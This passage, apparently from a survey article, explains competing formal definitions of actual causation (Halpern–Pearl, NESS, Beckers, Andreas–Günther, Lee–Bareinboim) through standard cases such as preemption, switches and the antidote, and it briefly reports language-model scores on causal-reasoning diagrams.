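Because the condition permits ties, the poison-only world is admissible under the first ranking and the antidote is still a cause. Requiring a strictly more normal world would exclude the poison-only world, but Halpern had considered and rejected that rule. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, the strict rule would imply that no voter caused the win.

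The repair is to rank poisoning as less normal than giving an antidote, which is reasonable. The lightning is still a cause, because a day with neither lightning nor arson is more normal than a day with both. This approach also handles the case of the two bodyguards and the poisoned coffee, because a world with the poison and no antidotes is no less normal than the actual one.

The appeal to normality can give the wrong result when harmful events are normal. Suppose someone tries to poison the victim on most mornings, and the bodyguard adds the antidote on a morning when nobody does. A world with poison and no antidote may then be at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival even though there was no poison in the coffee. Hitchcock's method avoids this result because it holds the absence of poison fixed, however unusual that absence is.

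The ranking also excludes some conditions that pass the but-for test. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a poison kills only because the victim's digestion is working properly. Failing digestion would have saved the victim, but a world with both poison and failing digestion is less normal than the actual one, so working digestion does not count as a cause. Hitchcock leaves open whether such background conditions are causes. Lewis wanted a definition to include them, and called singling out some causes "invidious discrimination".

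Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world needed to support the claim. To limit this freedom, they list several kinds of norm that psychologists have found to affect causal judgments:

- Statistical norms concern what usually happens. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whether a Mr Jones had left work at his usual time affected which alternatives people considered when they thought about the causes of his accident.
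- Moral norms concern what people ought to do. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's views on abortion can affect what they call the cause of a miscarriage.
- Institutional norms are rules that an organisation adopts. Knobe and Ben Fraser described a university department that let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to do so. People were more likely to call a professor's taking a pen a cause than an assistant's.
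- Norms of proper functioning concern how things such as hearts and spark plugs are supposed to work.

These experiments are good evidence that norms affect what people call a cause, but weaker evidence that norms affect what is a cause, because people asked about causes may partly be answering a question about blame. The kinds of norm can also conflict. If professors take pens every day despite the rule, taking them is statistically normal but breaks an institutional norm, and the list does not determine which norm to use.

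### Adding the missing variable

Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer, in *Cause Without Default* (2017), reject normality and blame the model instead. According to McDonald, they consider a normality parameter untenable and psychologically implausible, and they think that the right rules for choosing models make it unnecessary. On their view, the model of the coffee should include whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Let N be 1 if it did:

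- N = A ∧ ¬U
- S = U ∨ N

To test the antidote, we set U to 0, so that the coffee contains poison. The victim then dies without the antidote and survives with it. But N's actual value was 0, because there was no poison to neutralise, and clause (b) allows us to restore that value. With N at 0, the victim dies even with the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. The equations are the same as those for Suzy and Billy, and the antidote fails the test for the same reason as Billy's throw.

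However, adding the variable for "match only" to the model of the forest also stops the match from counting as a cause. Defenders of this reply therefore need a rule that permits the new variable for the coffee but not the one for the forest.

McDonald lists three widely accepted requirements for variables. The values of a variable must exclude one another, they must cover all the possibilities, and different variables must stand for distinct events. Lewis had already proposed the third requirement. Halpern and Hitchcock justify it by arguing that no intervention could make someone say "hello" loudly without making them say "hello".

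This requirement excludes "match only", since the match can't be the only source of fire if lightning has struck. It seems to exclude N too, since an antidote can't neutralise poison that isn't there, unless the poison and the antidote react to form a new compound. N can then stand for the presence of that compound, which someone could have added separately. If the two fires arrived together, the forest needn't contain any comparable event, so the requirement of distinctness gives some support to Blanchard and Schaffer.

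They also have to exclude the original model of the coffee because, as McDonald explains, on their account and Hitchcock's, one event causes another if they satisfy the definition in at least one apt model. The three-variable model meets all three requirements and implies no false counterfactuals. Hitchcock also requires a model to have enough variables to capture the "essential structure" of a situation, but he calls choosing a model more an art than a science.

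Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a more precise criterion, which is to keep adding variables and see whether the result stops changing. They expect a change only when a new variable creates a new path to the effect, as happened when they added variables for the two rocks hitting the bottle. Adding N also creates such a path, which counts against the smaller model of the coffee. But they leave the exact conditions for stability to future research, and Halpern's later proof means that, without normality, the result may never stop changing.

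The criteria do settle some other questions. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a camper who will start a forest fire in June unless there is already one in May. If a single variable records whether the fire happens in May, in June or not at all, as in Halpern and Pearl's treatment of Bennett's example, the equations imply that starting a fire in June would make the camper go camping beforehand. Using separate variables for May and June avoids this.

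The criteria are less decisive about switches. An engineer sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The train can't be on both tracks, so variables for its being on each one are not independent. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore recommend variables for whether each track is blocked. In that model, throwing the switch can be a cause of the train's arrival, because if the right track were blocked, the train would arrive only if the switch were thrown. To avoid this result, they appeal to normality again.

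Schaffer's wizards suggest a case that is harder to handle by adding variables. Suppose a death spell kills its victim at midnight unless someone has cast a protective spell that day, and no events occur between a spell and its effect. Someone casts the protective spell, but nobody casts the death spell. The protective spell seems no more a cause of survival than the antidote was, but there is no reaction or compound to include in the model. Blanchard and Schaffer could deny that such magic is possible, but Schaffer's argument for trumping depends on spells that work this way.

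McDonald defends the same general strategy as Blanchard and Schaffer. She also reports an argument by Tomasz Wysocki that adding normality doesn't solve the problem of matching equations.

### How much of causation stays objective

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation is partly subjective. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle people can check them by intervening. But nature does not determine a single correct set of variables or ranking of worlds. After a traffic accident, an engineer may name the design of the road as the cause, an educator the driver's poor training, and a sociologist the pub near the highway. The three can agree on all the equations and differ only in what they include in their models. Halpern and Hitchcock contrast this with the usual view among philosophers, who expect to analyse causation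 much as a chemist analyses a molecule.

Hitchcock had already argued that this leaves much of causation objective. The equations describe what he calls *token causal structure*, which includes whether the victim would have survived if the bodyguard had acted differently. This structure is enough to predict what will happen and decide how to intervene. He thinks we need actual causation mainly to work out afterwards who was responsible, and suspects that our judgments about it do not follow any single coherent concept.

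Dependence on norms causes the most trouble in judgments of responsibility. If breaking a rule helps make an act a cause, a court deciding cause in fact is already deciding part of the question of liability. A professor who takes a forbidden pen would count as a cause partly because of the rule, so being a cause would no longer be an independent reason to blame the professor. Blanchard and Schaffer's approach and later definitions that don't use normality avoid this problem, but a lawyer who relies on a model would still have to justify its variables to an opponent who prefers different ones.

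## New definitions of actual causation, 2018–2026

Halpern and Hitchcock used normality to keep switches from counting as causes. Since 2018, several authors have looked for a definition that excludes switches using the equations alone but still counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering. These aims are compatible in late preemption but conflict in early preemption, because a switch can have exactly the same equations as a preempting assassin.

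### Why the Halpern–Pearl definition counts switches as causes

Suppose a switch S sends current through one of two circuits, C1 and C2, and a light Y comes on if either circuit is live:

- S = 1
- C1 = S
- C2 = ¬S
- Y = C1 ∨ C2

Suppose a switch sends current to a light by one of two routes, C1 or C2. The switch is at 1, so C1 is live (C1 = 1), C2 is not (C2 = 0), and the light is on. If the switch had been at 0, C2 would have been live instead and the light would still have been on. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, take it as clear that the switch did not cause the light to be on, because it only determined the route, though Lewis would have disagreed.

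The switch is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. If we hold C2 at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, then C1 = 0 and Y = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so the light goes out. The switch is also a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. This calculation assumes that both circuits are dead at once, which wouldn't happen in either position of the switch. But the same method gives the right answer for the trainee assassin, where we hold the supervisor at not shooting even though the supervisor would have shot.

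If the model omits C1 and has the switch act on the light directly, its equations are C2 = ¬S and Y = S ∨ C2. The trainee example has the same equations, with the trainee's shot in place of S and the supervisor's in place of C2. A definition that uses only equations and values must therefore count both the switch and the trainee's shot as causes, or neither. Suzy's example has different equations, because Billy throws whatever she does.

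### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

In 2018 Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed a definition that excludes the switch. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, showed that it builds on a test from legal theory. Richard Wright had proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. The set consists of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the effect, but would not have been enough without the cause. In terms of structural equations:

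- X = x is a *direct NESS-cause* of Y = y if the actual values of X and some other variables guarantee Y = y through Y's equation, whatever the remaining variables do, and those other values do not guarantee it without X.
- X = x is a *NESS-cause* of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from X = x to Y = y.

The trainee's shot passes this test because it guarantees the death by itself. It doesn't matter that the supervisor would have shot if the trainee hadn't. Each of the two fires passes for the same reason.

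The test also avoids a mistake that the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition still makes. In a variant of the loaded-gun example, C shoots the prisoner if and only if B does not, so that D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C and C = ¬B. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot and C does. Beckers uses equations of this form to show that the 2005 definition counts a non-cause as a cause, in this case A's loading of the gun. In the contingency where B shoots, C doesn't, and the death depends on the loading. The 2005 revision requires the prisoner still to die when we set B back to not shooting, and this condition is met because C then shoots. A's loading is not a NESS-cause, because it was not a necessary part of any set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the death.

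NESS-causation is transitive, so it counts too many things as causes. The boulder's fall made the hiker duck, and ducking guaranteed survival, so the fall is a NESS-cause of the hiker's survival. Beckers and Vennekens therefore added the condition that some alternative value of X would not have been a NESS-cause of the same effect. The boulder's fall fails this condition because the absence of a falling boulder would also have guaranteed survival. The switch also fails it, because at 1 it lights the lamp through C1, and at 0 it would have lit the lamp through C2.

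Unfortunately, preempting causes fail in the same way. If the trainee had not shot, this would have made the supervisor shoot and kill the victim. If Suzy had not thrown, her rock would not have hit the bottle, so Billy's would have shattered it. Since not acting would also have been a NESS-cause of the effect, neither the trainee nor Suzy counts as a cause. Beckers notes that the definition handles standard cases of preemption only with information about timing and probability, which the 2018 paper supplied separately from the equations.

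Beckers's 2020 revision compares the paths by which different values of X lead to the effect. X = x must be a NESS-cause of Y = y along some path, and some other value of X must not be a NESS-cause of Y = y along that path or along any path made only from its variables. The trainee's shot is again a cause, because it kills the victim directly, while not shooting would lead to the death through the supervisor. Suzy's throw is also a cause again, because it leads to the effect through SH alone, while not throwing would do so through SH and BH. The boulder is still not a cause, because without it the hiker survives by the direct path, whose variables are all on the original path.

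However, the switch now counts as a cause. When set to 1, it works through C1, and if set to 0, it would work through C2, so the two routes are as different as the trainee's and the supervisor's. Lee and Bareinboim note that Beckers did not discuss this consequence.

### Dependence in a simplified model

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, instead bases a new definition on what causal claims are useful for. The definition allows equations that leave a variable's value open. X = x is a cause of Y = y if Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x in the original model or in a *structural simplification* of it. This dependence requires only that Y *might* have been different.

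A structural simplification removes arrows from the graph. After an arrow is removed, no other route may remain between the two variables it joined, and every counterfactual dependence that holds in the actual situation must still hold. When an equation loses a variable, its new result may be any value that the old equation gives for some value of the missing variable.

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, Beckers removes the arrow from BH to BS. The bottle then shatters if her rock hits it, and may or may not shatter if her rock doesn't. So if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, and her throw is a cause. The only other arrow we may remove is the one from BT to BH. Removing either arrow disconnects Billy's throw from the bottle, so his throw is not a cause.

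The switch satisfies the definition in the same way as Suzy's throw. Lee and Bareinboim remove the arrow from C2 to Y. The light is then on if C1 is live, and may be on or off if C1 is dead, so it might have been off if the switch had been at 0.

Beckers suggests that the definition vindicates the old idea that causation is counterfactual dependence, if possibility is understood very broadly. Under the original equations, though, the bottle could not have survived if Suzy had not thrown. We can justifiably say it might have survived only if we are uncertain of the model, and Beckers uses this uncertainty to motivate the simplifications. But in the story, we know that Billy's aim was good.

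### Leaving the cause and effect open

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther try to avoid asking what would have happened without the cause. Their 2025 definition suspends judgment about whether the cause C and the effect E happened, then adds C and checks whether E follows. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, counts this as their seventh definition since 2020. It applies to variables that are simply true or false. C and E must both be true, and there must be a selection of the actual facts and of the equations such that:

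- the selection settles neither C nor E;
- adding any more actual facts would settle at least one of them;
- E follows from the selection once an intervention makes C true;
- the selection includes the equation of every variable downstream of C;
- each omitted fact about a variable that is neither upstream nor downstream of C is more deviant than its negation.

To apply this to the trainee, we need a variable R for whether the supervisor is ready to step in, so that S = R ∧ ¬T and V = T ∨ S. Without R, the equations alone imply that the victim dies, so we can't leave the death open. With R, we can keep the fact that the supervisor didn't shoot and omit the fact that the supervisor was ready. This leaves open whether the trainee shot and whether the victim died, and adding the fact that the trainee shot implies that the victim died. So the shot is a cause, provided a ready supervisor is more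 deviant than an unready one.

The last condition also excludes the switch and the antidote. For the switch, R would specify whether the other circuit works, and a working circuit is normal. For the antidote, we would have to leave open whether anyone had poisoned the coffee, and the absence of poison is also normal.

Beckers objects that Andreas and Günther now rely on deviancy to distinguish early preemption from switches, although they previously did so by structure and criticised other definitions for failing to do the same. If backup supervisors are a normal part of every mission, their definition no longer counts the trainee's shot as a cause.

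Beckers also proves that the definition is equivalent to a counterfactual one. The counterfactual version drops the conditions about leaving C and E open and requires instead that the selection does not imply E after an intervention makes C false, and that no larger set of actual facts has this property. The two versions agree in every model, so no example can favour one over the other. Beckers accepts that only one of two equivalent definitions might describe what causation consists in, but argues that Andreas and Günther defended their approach by its verdicts, and that both versions use the same basic concepts.

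### Lee and Bareinboim's three conditions

Lee and Bareinboim's definition, published in May 2026, combines dependence and production, which Hall had treated as separate concepts of causation. X = x causes Y = y if some alternative value x′ for X and some possibly empty set W of other variables, with values w′, meet the three conditions in the table. The values w′ may differ from the variables' actual values, but W may contain only variables that would keep their actual values if we set X to x′ and did nothing else.

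| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Setting X to x′ and W to w′ changes Y. No smaller selection of these variables could change Y, even if we gave the ones from W other values. |
| Production | A path of arrows leads from X to Y without passing through W. Every variable between X and Y on this path changes its value under the same intervention, and is itself a cause of Y = y under this definition. |
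| Asymmetry | If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the conditions of dependence and production for Y = y. |

Under the restriction on W, the switch isn't a cause. Changing S changes both circuits, so W must be empty, and the light then stays on. The boulder isn't a cause either, even in the larger model where Halpern's 2015 definition counts it as one. Without the boulder, the hiker doesn't duck and there is no boulder a metre away, so we can't hold either variable fixed. But with two fires, removing one leaves the other burning, so we can put the other fire in W and set it to 0. This makes each fire a cause by itself, not just part of one.

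For the rocks, the equations are SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH, as before.

| Step | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of W | BT, set to 0 | SH, set to 0 |
| Is W allowed? | Yes: Billy throws whether or not Suzy does | Yes: Suzy's rock hits whether or not Billy throws |
| Dependence | Passes: with neither throw the bottle survives, and neither change is enough alone | Passes: with no hit from Suzy and no throw from Billy the bottle survives |
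| Production | Passes: SH changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause | Fails: BH was 0 and stays at 0 |
| Asymmetry | Passes | Not needed |

Applying the definition again shows that SH is a cause. If we set SH and BT to 0, the bottle survives. The arrow from SH to BS is direct, so there are no variables between them to check. Asymmetry holds because a hit from Suzy's rock always breaks the bottle. Asymmetry also holds for Suzy's throw. Suppose she doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. If she had thrown, the bottle would also have broken, whatever Billy did, so the shattering does not depend on her not throwing.

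The requirement that no smaller change be enough resolves some older counterexamples. In the original loaded gun case, A's loading can make a difference to the death only if W includes C's shot, but removing that shot alone saves the prisoner, so the loading is not a cause. The sergeant's order is also not a cause if each officer can order an advance, order a retreat or stay silent. W would have to include the major's order, and changing that order to "retreat" is enough to change what the soldiers do. If each officer can only order an advance or stay silent, the soldiers' equation has the same form as the one for two fires, and both orders are causes. Lee and Bareinboim avoid this by leaving the sergeant out of the soldiers' equation, but that assumes from the start that his order is not a cause.

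The next table shows the results of applying these definitions to the switch, late preemption and symmetric overdetermination. It also includes the trainee example, with the equations S = ¬T and V = T ∨ S.

| Definition | Switch | Suzy's throw | Each of two fires | Trainee's shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl (2001, 2005, 2015) | Cause | Cause | Cause (in 2015, part of one) | Cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2018), without timing or probability | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
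| Beckers (2020) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers (2025) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim (2026) | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Usual judgment | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

### Early preemption as a modelling question

Lee and Bareinboim describe their definition as the first for standard structural causal models to classify switches, preemption and symmetric overdetermination correctly, but it handles only late preemption. If a trainee shoots someone whom a supervisor would otherwise have shot, the definition doesn't count the trainee's shot as a cause of the death. The supervisor's behaviour depends on the trainee's, so it can't be held fixed, and the victim dies either way. For the same reason, the definition doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering if Billy holds his rock back on seeing her throw.

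Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge this and illustrate it with a coarse model. Let X be the preempting event, B the backup, and Y the effect, with Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X). If B = 1, the equation reduces to Y = X ∨ ¬X, which is 1 whatever X is, so X is not a cause. They argue that any definition that excludes switches must give the same answer, and conclude that telling preemption from switching is a problem for the modeler.

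The answer also depends on treating the backup as a fixed background condition. If the backup is instead a variable B, then X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X) always has the same value as X ∨ B, which is the equation for two fires. The definition then counts both the preempting event and the preempted backup as causes.

Lee and Bareinboim suggest two ways to make Suzy's throw a cause when Billy holds back. A modeller can let BS record whose rock broke the bottle, so that her throw passes the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl had rejected this device as close to cheating. The modeller can instead borrow the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by another person breaks a causal chain. The modeller then marks Billy's decision as voluntary, deletes the arrows into it and fixes it at its actual value, so that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. But the doctrine doesn't help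 with an automatic gun that fires whenever the trainee doesn't, and the trainee's shot seems just as much a cause of the death in that case.

Adding ordinary variables can also change the verdict, but the change is not always an improvement. Let R be 1 if the supervisor is ready and G be 1 if the trainee's gun works, and suppose both are actually 1.

| Model | Is the trainee's shot a cause? | Reason |
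|---|---|---|
| S = ¬T; V = T ∨ S | No | W must be empty, and the victim dies either way |
| S = R ∧ ¬T; V = T ∨ S | Yes | W can contain R, set to 0 |
| S = R ∧ ¬T; V = (T ∧ G) ∨ S | No | Asymmetry fails |

If the trainee had not shot in the last model, the supervisor would have. In that case, had the trainee's gun been broken, the death would have depended on the trainee's *not* shooting. Shooting and not shooting therefore both satisfy dependence and production. Lee and Bareinboim use equivalent equations as an example of a switch.

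The added variables don't change how T, S and V would respond to interventions on one another. Halpern had shown that adding variables of this kind can reverse the verdicts of the Halpern–Pearl definition infinitely often. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this can't happen to their definition in Halpern's example, because under certain conditions a verdict of "not a cause" is permanent. The last model meets those conditions, so as long as the arrow from T to V remains, adding more variables of this kind will not make the trainee's shot a cause again. In late preemption, by contrast, Suzy's throw remains a cause when a variable for her accuracy is added.

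### The antidote again

The definition uses only equations and values, so the argument from matching equations applies to it. The antidote in the unpoisoned coffee, where S = A ∨ U, must get the same verdict as each of two fires. We put U, the absence of poison, in W and set it to 0, so the coffee is poisoned and the victim dies without the antidote. Production holds automatically because no variable lies between A and S. Asymmetry also holds, because adding the antidote guarantees survival, so survival can't depend on leaving it out. By this definition, the antidote is therefore a cause of survival.

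Lee and Bareinboim accept this verdict. They attribute the contrary intuition to the fact that coffee is normally unpoisoned, and suggest that anyone who wants to respect that intuition can add a normality ranking afterwards. They kept normality out of the definition so that readers could tell which verdicts follow from structure.

Blanchard and Schaffer's extra variable N, for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, reverses the result. With N = A ∧ ¬U and S = U ∨ N, the only path from A to S runs through N. N is actually 0 and stays 0 when we remove the antidote and suppose there is poison, so production fails, as it did for Billy's throw. But the variable for "match only" still excludes the arsonist's match as a cause, so the new definition needs the same rule for choosing variables as the older definitions.

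In the assistant bodyguard example, the assistant's friend Buddy adds poison only because the antidote is already there. This example has the same equations as the trainee example. On this definition, the assistant's antidote did not cause the victim's survival, which agrees with many people's judgment. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition correctly counts the trainee's shot as a cause but wrongly counts the antidote as one too. Lee and Bareinboim's definition counts neither as a cause, so it is wrong about the shot.

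### Other approaches and current use

Some recent work doesn't use structural equations or interventions. Paul Noordhof's book *A Variety of Causes* (2020) continues Lewis's approach. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues proved in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) that Halpern's 2015 definition can be stated equivalently in terms of similarity between possible states, without interventions. In their version, a small miracle is a minimal change to the causal rules. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) studies causes in systems that change both continuously and in steps, using the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions.

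Speed is one reason to prefer Lee and Bareinboim's definition. They tested their algorithm on random models in which every variable is 0 or 1. When no variable had more than three direct causes, the median check took under a second with 20 variables. Their checkers for Halpern's 2015 definition and the two NESS-based definitions exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. But the new definition covers only causes that consist of one variable's value, and Lee and Bareinboim leave joint causes for later work.

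Two papers from later in 2026 nevertheless use Halpern's 2015 definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (September 2026) adopts it while listing several of Beckers's alternatives. Woydt and colleagues chose it in November because it is clear and makes checking a proposed cause easier than the original version does. It also holds variables only at their actual values, which lets them replace a search through alternative values with a single lookup. Their algorithm is the first proven to find all the actual causes of an event and nothing else, and it is practical for models of up to 15 variables. Because it follows the 2015 definition exactly, it would list the position of the switch among the causes of the light.

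## Whether the search for a definition is converging

In 1973, Lewis argued for the counterfactual analysis partly because philosophers who defined causation by regularities had kept failing to deal with counterexamples. More than a quarter of a century later, Maudlin wrote in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* that it was time to assess Lewis's own programme. The assessment depends on what counts as progress. Researchers could be settling on one definition, keeping several that agree about more and more cases, making repairs that last longer, or learning why definitions fail even if none succeeds.

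### One definition, or longer-lasting repairs

Researchers are not settling on one definition. In 2013 L. A. Paul and Ned Hall ended a book-length survey by calling the prospects of a simple, unified and intuitive theory "dim", according to Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*. Researchers have since published at least a dozen definitions and don't even agree on what form a definition should take. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, test whether the effect follows from the cause in a model that leaves the effect open, and say that their definition captures more scenarios than any that applies the but-for test under contingencies. This disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Beckers proved that Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition is equivalent to a counterfactual one.

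Repairs are not clearly lasting longer either. The table shows how long some authors kept a definition before changing it.

| Definition | Years | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's chains of dependence | 1973–1986 | Late preemption |
| Lewis's quasi-dependence | 1986–1999 | Trumping, double prevention and other cases |
| Halpern and Pearl, first version | 2001–2005 | The loaded gun |
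| Halpern and Pearl, second version | 2005–2015 | Weslake's lamp and Livengood's voters |
| Beckers and Vennekens | 2018–2020 | Preemption required extra information about timing |
| Beckers's revision | 2020–2025 | A new motivation; the verdicts hardly changed |

The shorter intervals between definitions and their counterexamples don't show that definitions are getting worse, because more people now look for counterexamples and a causal model makes them quick to check. A definition's continued use also doesn't necessarily mean that it is correct. People still use Halpern's 2015 definition after eleven years, although it counts switches as causes.

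A repair can also make a definition fail on a case it used to handle. Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour give an example in their review of *Actual Causality*, the 2016 book in which Halpern adds normality to the 2015 definition. That definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause by considering a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and Billy's rock misses. But Billy's aim is good and nothing is in his way, so this situation is less normal than what actually happened. If the definition excludes it for that reason, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, and only the two throws together are. Halpern replies that the situation "does not seem so abnormal". Rosenberg and Glymour object that he gives no reason for this except that his definition needs it.

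### Agreement about cases

There has been more progress on particular cases. Most recent definitions agree about Suzy and Billy and the two simultaneous fires, but not about the switch or the trainee assassin.

Vervoort and Nikolaev relied on this kind of agreement when they tested language models on causation. They used neuron diagrams, a notation Lewis popularised, in which circles stand for neurons that fire or stay silent and lines show which neurons stimulate or block which others. They described 25 diagrams in words (for example, "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2") and asked each model whether the last event occurs and what causes it. Their answer key followed Paul and Hall's book where possible and their own judgment elsewhere.

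| Model | Date of test | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–2024 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | February 2025 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | February 2025 | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-3.5 had found the right causes in only one diagram. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 test asked for short answers and only the earliest causes. All these models are now old, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

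To check the answer key, Vervoort and Nikolaev wrote a definition by looking for patterns in the diagrams. It applies the plain but-for test to most events. If an event occurs and has several onward connections, they imagine it absent but keep blocked anything it blocks outside its shortest route to the effect. This definition fits all 25 diagrams. They then found another diagram in Paul and Hall's book that might require them to extend the exception to events that directly stimulate such a branching event.

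The familiar story of Suzy and Billy requires the same extension. In the usual five equations, Suzy's throw has only one onward connection, to her rock's hitting the bottle, so the plain but-for test applies and her throw does not count as a cause. When two fires reach a house together, neither fire counts as a cause. The definition gets these two well-known cases wrong, although it fits 25 others.

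### Untested cases

In 2010, Clark Glymour and colleagues criticised the literature in general for "induction from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction of the possible examples and counterexamples" (quoted in Dyrkolbotn, *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017).

Arithmetic supports them. Suppose that an effect has *n* possible causes, that every variable is either 1 or 0, and that the possible causes don't influence one another. The labels are arbitrary, so let every actual value be 1. The effect's equation must then give 1 when all the possible causes are 1, but it can give either value for any other combination. This allows 2^(2ⁿ − 1) models, which is 8 for two possible causes, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. If we count models that differ only in the names of the causes as one, more than 1,300 still remain for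 four causes. By comparison, Vervoort and Nikolaev put the number of diagrams in Paul and Hall's book at about 50.

Most of the untested models are probably uninteresting. A computer could apply any of the recent definitions to all the small ones, but people have no opinions about most of these models, so there would be nothing to compare the results with.

Some untested models do matter, however. Rosenberg and Glymour found one with three variables that they believe nobody had discussed. A gang leader orders an obedient follower to join in a murder, and both shoot the victim at the same moment. Either shot would have been enough. With L for the leader's action, G for the follower's and D for the death:

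- L = 1
- G = L
- D = L ∨ G

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the leader is a cause, because if the leader had not shot, nobody would have. The follower is not part of a cause. If only the follower's action changes, the leader's shot still kills the victim. Changing both actions saves the victim, but changing the leader's alone is enough, so the follower's change is unnecessary.

Halpern told the reviewers that he accepts this result. They agree that it would be right for a machine, where L is a component stuck on and the repair is to replace it. But they call it "morally intolerable" for a murder, because it implies that a gunman who obeys orders causes nothing.

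Other definitions differ on whether the follower is a cause. The 2001 and 2005 Halpern–Pearl definitions count the follower as a cause, because the death depends on the follower's shot once we suppose that the leader doesn't shoot. Beckers's 2020 definition does too, because the follower's shot by itself guarantees the death. Lee and Bareinboim's definition doesn't, because changing the leader's action alone saves the victim. Agreement about Suzy and Billy therefore doesn't extend to this simpler model, which was missing from the usual examples.

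Dyrkolbotn describes another case, in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, Halpern's 2015 definition counts her as the only cause, since changing her dose to zero saves Bob. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, that would not have saved him, because Jane's half would have completed the lethal dose. Saving him then requires changing both women's actions, so Jane becomes part of a cause. The 2015 definition was more stable than its predecessors in the similar case about pollution, but here its answer depends on whether Julie could have given nothing, even though each woman acts the same way in both versions.

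Dyrkolbotn concludes that researchers should test definitions against general principles as well as examples. His own principle is, roughly, that we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. He argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate it. A principle like this covers many models at once, which partly answers Glymour's complaint. But someone who thinks Jane contributed nothing to Bob's death can reject the principle, so we still have to rely on judgments about cases.

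### The comparison with knowledge

The search for a definition of knowledge since Gettier's 1963 paper has run into a version of the same problem. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. This is a but-for test for beliefs, and a backup can defeat it. In one of Nozick's examples, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry, and she would have believed them. She therefore fails the test, even though she knows he is well because she can see him.

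Nozick's repair was to hold the grandmother's method fixed. If her grandson had been ill and she had still judged by looking at him, she would not have believed that he was well. Hitchcock likewise held fixed the fact that the backup assassin did not shoot. Both repairs need a rule for what to hold fixed. For knowledge, the rule must specify how narrowly to describe a method, such as "looking" or "looking at a familiar face in good light". For causation, it must specify which variables belong in the model. In both subjects, describing the same story differently can reverse the answer.

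An important difference is that causal models let us compute what a definition implies about a case. A philosopher who says that knowledge requires a reliable method can answer a counterexample by arguing about what "reliable" means. Halpern can't answer the gang example this way. Given the three equations, his definition excludes the follower, so he has to accept that result, change the definition or reject the model.

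Equations also let researchers prove that whole classes of definitions fail. For example, the antidote and lightning cases have matching models, so no definition that uses only equations and values can distinguish them. Similar proofs show that two definitions agree in every model, or that adding variables can repeatedly reverse a definition's verdict.

This is the best evidence of progress. Lewis could only test quasi-dependence on one story after another, but a researcher today can tell from the equations that no purely structural definition will separate the switch from the trainee assassin. However, such proofs start from a model, and they can't show that it is the right model of the story or that the trainee's shot is a cause and the switch is not. Those judgments come from people, and some philosophers think people make them badly.

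### Keeping the but-for test

In *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, David Coady defends the but-for test by arguing that there is no such thing as preemption. He redescribes each supposed case as either ordinary causation or symmetric overdetermination, depending on the context. He does this by distinguishing several events that happen at the same place and time but differ in how much they could have varied.

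When Merlin turns the prince into a frog, for example, one event is essentially just a spell, and another is essentially a spell for turning a prince into a frog. If the first event had not occurred, Merlin would have cast no spell, and Morgana's would have turned the prince into a frog. If the second had not occurred, Coady argues, Merlin would have cast a different spell and the prince would have become something else. The second event therefore passes the but-for test, but no version of Morgana's spell does.

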